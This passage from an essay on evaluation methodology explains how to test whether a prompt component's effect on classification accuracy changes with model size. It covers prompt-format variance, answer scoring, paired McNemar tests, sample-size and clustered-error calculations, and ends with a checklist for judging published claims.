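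The best prompt format for one model often isn't the best for another, even in the same family. Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) found this in *Mind Your Format*, where they counted 216 plausible formats for SST-2 alone and tested 21 models with ten random formats and three sets of exemplars. A researcher who tunes the wording on the largest model and uses it for all sizes therefore gives that model an advantage. Voronov and colleagues also found that the advantage of some improved prompting methods became less clear when they varied the format, and they suspect that many published gains come from a lucky choice of format.

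It is better to draw the wordings at random, use the same ones for every size, and compute the effect of the component separately within each wording. The number of wordings matters more than many researchers assume. Suppose the true effect of a component varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points and between sets of exemplars with one of 2 points. Suppose also that the choice of 2,000 test texts contributes a standard error of 0.7 points. If these sources are independent, the standard error of the average effect is

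√(3² / wordings + 2² / exemplar sets + 0.7²)

With one wording and one set of exemplars, this is 3.7 points. Using ten times as many texts would reduce it only to 3.6, but using ten wordings and five sets of exemplars would reduce it to 1.5.

A full experiment is large but feasible. Four of the eight prompts contain exemplars and need 50 versions each, and the other four need 10 each. With five model sizes and 2,000 texts, that makes 2.4 million classifications, not counting the controls. Mizrahi and colleagues ran about 6.5 million.

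### Unreadable and unfinished answers

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models questions in 12 different wordings. They first used conventional scoring, which on multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model read the full answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper gives the new range as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a deviation across 12 wordings and is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

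Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are less sensitive to wording than researchers had believed. This is convincing for average scores but less so for individual answers, because an average can stay stable while many answers change from wrong to right or right to wrong. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each of the six sets, and 27% of the questions were answered correctly with some wordings and incorrectly with others. On the hardest set of science questions, the figure was 48%.

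Using a model as judge also adds another prompt that can affect the result. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the judging prompt changed which model ranked first when the judge checked answers for correctness, and GPT-4o moved between first and third place. The order stayed the same when the judge rated dialogues. Classification rarely needs a judge, because a program can accept harmless variants such as "Positive." and "The sentiment is positive" and count everything else as unreadable. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, a carefully written program for maths answers was about as stable as the judge.

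A prompt component can change how many of a model's answers are readable without changing how well the model classifies. Suppose 80% of answers are readable under the baseline prompt and 90% of those are right, so accuracy is 72%. With exemplars, all answers are readable and 88% are right. Accuracy has risen by 16 points, although the model may have become slightly worse at the task. A study should therefore report the share of readable answers, the overall accuracy, and the accuracy on texts where the model gave a readable answer under both prompts.

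Researchers must also allow enough tokens for the model to finish. Guo and colleagues allowed 512 tokens per response and 2,048 for their longest reasoning method. A fixed limit can disadvantage models that write more, so researchers should report the share of responses that reach it next to each score.

When the prompt asks for reasons, the study should also check that the model gave them. In Luz de Araujo and Roth's experiment, only Zephyr and ChatGPT did. Leaving out the texts for which a model gave no reasons could bias the comparison, because those texts may be the easy ones. The study should include every text in the main result and report the share of responses that contain reasons beside it.

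### Choosing the rules and the texts

Whoever writes the rules should not have seen the test texts. If researchers try several versions and report the best, they should choose it on one set of texts and score it on another. Suppose nine definitions have no effect, and each measured effect has an independent random error of 1 point. The best of the nine will still appear to help by about 1.5 points on average. Testing all the definitions on the same texts makes the errors less independent, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Amini and Ciaramita's results have a similar weakness because they reported each method's best score across different numbers of examples.

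The study should also repeat the test without the applicable rule. If the study concerns adherence to a definition, it should include texts whose correct label changes with the definition.

The test texts may also have been in the model's training data. Amini and Ciaramita avoided part of this problem by choosing datasets that were not used in Flan-T5's instruction tuning, which included SST-2. For most current models, only the developer can check this. Paschalides and colleagues say they couldn't rule out earlier exposure to their datasets. Texts written after a model's release are the safest choice. If there are none, researchers can test rewritten versions of the old texts, since a model that relies on memorized text should do worse on them.

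### A paired test

Two prompts tested on the same texts should be compared text by text. McNemar's test does this with the following statistic:

statistic = (fixed − broken)² / (fixed + broken)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05. In this made-up example, two sets of rules each raise accuracy on 1,000 texts from 70% to 72%.

| | First set of rules | Second set of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed predictions | 60 | 210 |
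| Broken predictions | 40 | 190 |
| Change in accuracy | +2 points | +2 points |
| McNemar statistic | 20² / 100 = 4.0 | 20² / 400 = 1.0 |
| p-value | 0.046 | 0.32 |
| 95% interval for the change | 0.0 to +4.0 points | −1.9 to +5.9 points |

The test statistic is four times as large for the first set of rules, although the accuracies are identical. Even the first result is borderline, since the exact test gives p = 0.057. With the second set, the predictions under the two prompts differ on 400 texts. Two unrelated classifiers with these accuracies would differ on about 412, so the model's errors with these rules are nearly unrelated to its errors without them, which the accuracies alone would not show.

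An unpaired test treats the scores as if they came from different texts. It would give a standard error of about 2 points in both cases, so neither result would be significant. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends analysing the difference on each question whenever two sets of results cover the same questions. For macro-F1, which isn't an average over texts, researchers can use resampling instead, as Paschalides and colleagues did.

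The paired approach also shows how many texts a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the usual 5% level, the number is roughly

texts = 7.85 × share of predictions that change / effect²

Detecting an effect of 2 points takes about 2,000 texts if the component changes 10% of the predictions and about 7,900 if it changes 40%. Miller's example, which uses continuous scores, needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points. SST-2's 872 validation sentences are enough to detect an effect of 3 points if 10% of the predictions change, so a one-point gain on SST-2 is very weak evidence that the component helps.

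### Random answers, related texts and repeated testing

A score that varies little between runs can still be imprecise, because it also depends on which sentences are tested. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 94.0% on those 872 sentences, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points over five runs. But the score would vary more across different samples of 872 sentences of the same kind, with a standard error of √(0.94 × 0.06 / 872), or about 0.8 points.

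Running the baseline prompt twice shows how many predictions change even when the prompt stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly compares two samples from the same model as a null test, in which any apparent effect must be noise. If two baseline runs disagree on 6% of the texts and adding rules changes the predictions for 10%, most of those changes may be noise.

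Miller advises against making the model always choose its most probable answer merely to reduce this noise, because that changes the behaviour under study and can make the remaining variance larger. He recommends averaging several answers to each question instead. In his example, averaging two answers per question reduces the variance of the score by a third, and four reduces it by half.

Related texts cause a more serious error. HateCheck contains many sentences that differ only in the group they mention, and a model will often get all of them right or all of them wrong. Treating them as independent makes the standard error too small. The correction depends on the number of texts in a group, *m*, and the correlation between their results, *ρ*:

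true standard error = naive standard error × √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With seven versions of each sentence and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error doubles. A McNemar statistic of 4.0 would fall to 1.0. On a reading comprehension test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

Paschalides and colleagues accounted for related texts by resampling them in whole groups. Each group in HateCheck contained every case made from the same template, and each group in Dynamic contained a text and the versions annotators made by changing a few words. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Messing (2026) found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026), whose statistical methods are all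 decades old, handles both paired and grouped comparisons.

A study with many models and datasets will also find some effects by chance. Among 28 independent comparisons with no true effect, about 1.4 would have p < 0.05, and the chance of at least one is 76%. Paschalides and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 28 comparisons, a result needs p < 0.0018 to be significant, or a McNemar statistic of about 9.8. The statistic for the result with 60 fixed and 40 broken predictions is far lower.

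### Testing whether the effect changes with size

A component's effect can be significant in a small model but not in a large one even if the effect doesn't depend on size, though researchers often conclude from such results that it does. Suppose rules raise a small model's measured accuracy by 3 points and a large model's by 1 point, each with a standard error of 1.4 points. The first effect is significant (3 / 1.4 = 2.1) and the second is not (1 / 1.4 = 0.7). But the difference between them is 2 points, and if the errors are independent, its standard error is √(1.4² + 1.4²), or about 2 points, so the data are compatible with an equal effect in both models.

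The quantity to test is the difference between the two effects:

(large model with rules − large model without) − (small model with rules − small model without)

Researchers can compute the difference between a component's effects in two models for each text and then average these differences, so the comparison remains paired. Testing this difference takes more data than testing the effect in one model. If rules change 10% of each model's predictions, and the changes in one model are independent of those in the other, detecting a 2-point difference between the effects takes about 3,900 texts, twice as many as detecting a 2-point effect in one model.

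A logistic regression on the results from all model sizes can predict the log-odds of a correct answer from the presence of the component, the logarithm of the number of parameters, and the product of the two. The coefficient of the product shows how the effect changes with size. The regression should also allow for differences between texts, wordings and sets of exemplars. A single coefficient can't describe a benefit that rises and then falls, so researchers should also plot the effect at each size.

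An insignificant result in large models doesn't show that an effect has disappeared, because the study may have been too small to detect it. Researchers should decide beforehand what counts as negligible, for example less than 1 point in either direction, and check whether the whole 90% confidence interval falls inside that range. If 10% of predictions change, 1,000 texts give an interval of about ±1.6 points, which is too wide even when the measured effect is exactly zero. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 2,700 texts.

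### Percentage points and log-odds

Whether an effect shrinks with model size can depend on how researchers express it. The odds of a correct answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. At 60% accuracy, the log-odds are ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41. The first two rows of the table use invented accuracies. The others use accuracies from Khan, who added a request to think step by step in a maths experiment, and Ovcharov, who added exemplars in a news task.

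| Change in accuracy | Points | Share of errors removed | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% → 70% | +10 | 25% | +0.44 |
| 94% → 96% | +2 | 33% | +0.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini, maths: 86% → 91% | +5 | 36% | +0.50 |
| GPT-5, maths: 94.0% → 96.4% | +2.4 | 39% | +0.52 |
| Qwen3 8B, news: 35.8% → 73.0% | +37.3 | 58% | +1.58 |
| Qwen3 32B, news: 57.8% → 72.5% | +14.7 | 35% | +0.66 |

In the invented example, the effect for the more accurate model is one-fifth as large in percentage points, nearly the same in log-odds, and larger as a share of errors. Khan's results follow the same pattern, but they are too imprecise to show that the two effects are equal in log-odds. If GPT-4o-mini had solved one more problem with the step-by-step prompt, its change in log-odds would have been 0.63 instead of 0.50.

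For the Qwen3 models, the effect of exemplars is smaller in the larger model on all three measures. The difference of 22.6 points is unlikely to be chance. Its standard error would be about 8 points even if the exemplars changed as many predictions as the published accuracies allow, assuming that the two models' errors are independent. This is reasonably good evidence that exemplars helped the larger model less on that task, though they may have mostly repaired the format of the smaller model's answers.

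Someone deciding whether to add a component usually needs the change in percentage points, which gives the number of additional correct labels per 100 items. Log-odds are more useful for checking whether an effect shrinks only because a strong model has few errors left, but they can mislead when some labels are wrong. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores about 97%, so a small change near that limit may represent a large change in how well the model classifies. The numbers of fixed and broken predictions are useful in either case, and every study could publish them.

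If a component raises a small model's accuracy and lowers a large model's, the two effects have opposite signs whether they are measured in percentage points, log-odds or share of errors. A well-measured reversal is therefore stronger evidence that the effect changes with model size than a benefit that only gets smaller.

### Judging a published claim

| Question | Reassuring answer | Reason for doubt |
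|---|---|---|
| Does the component differ from the baseline only in content? | Controls of equal length, including irrelevant rules | The new prompt is several times longer and has no control |
| How many wordings and sets of exemplars did the study use? | About ten wordings and five sets, the same for every size | One prompt, or a prompt tuned on one of the models |
| Do the models differ only in size? | At least four sizes from one family, with a second family as a check | Two models from different generations |
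| Could the program read the answers? | The study counts unreadable and unfinished answers separately | The baseline score is below chance |
| Did the model do what the prompt asked? | The study reports how often it wrote reasons | Small models receive the request but nobody checked the output |
| Were the rules chosen on other texts? | Separate texts for choosing and scoring | The study reports the best of several versions on the same texts |
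| How many predictions changed? | Counts of fixed and broken predictions, with a paired test | Two accuracies and no counts |
| Are the texts independent? | The analysis resamples groups of related texts | Thousands of cases from a few hundred templates |
| How many comparisons did the study make? | A correction for all of them | One significant result among dozens |
| Did the study test the change with size? | An interval for the difference between the effects | "Significant in the small model but not in the large one" |
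| Does the conclusion depend on the measure? | The effect reverses, or shrinks in both points and log-odds | It shrinks only in points, and the large model starts above 90% |
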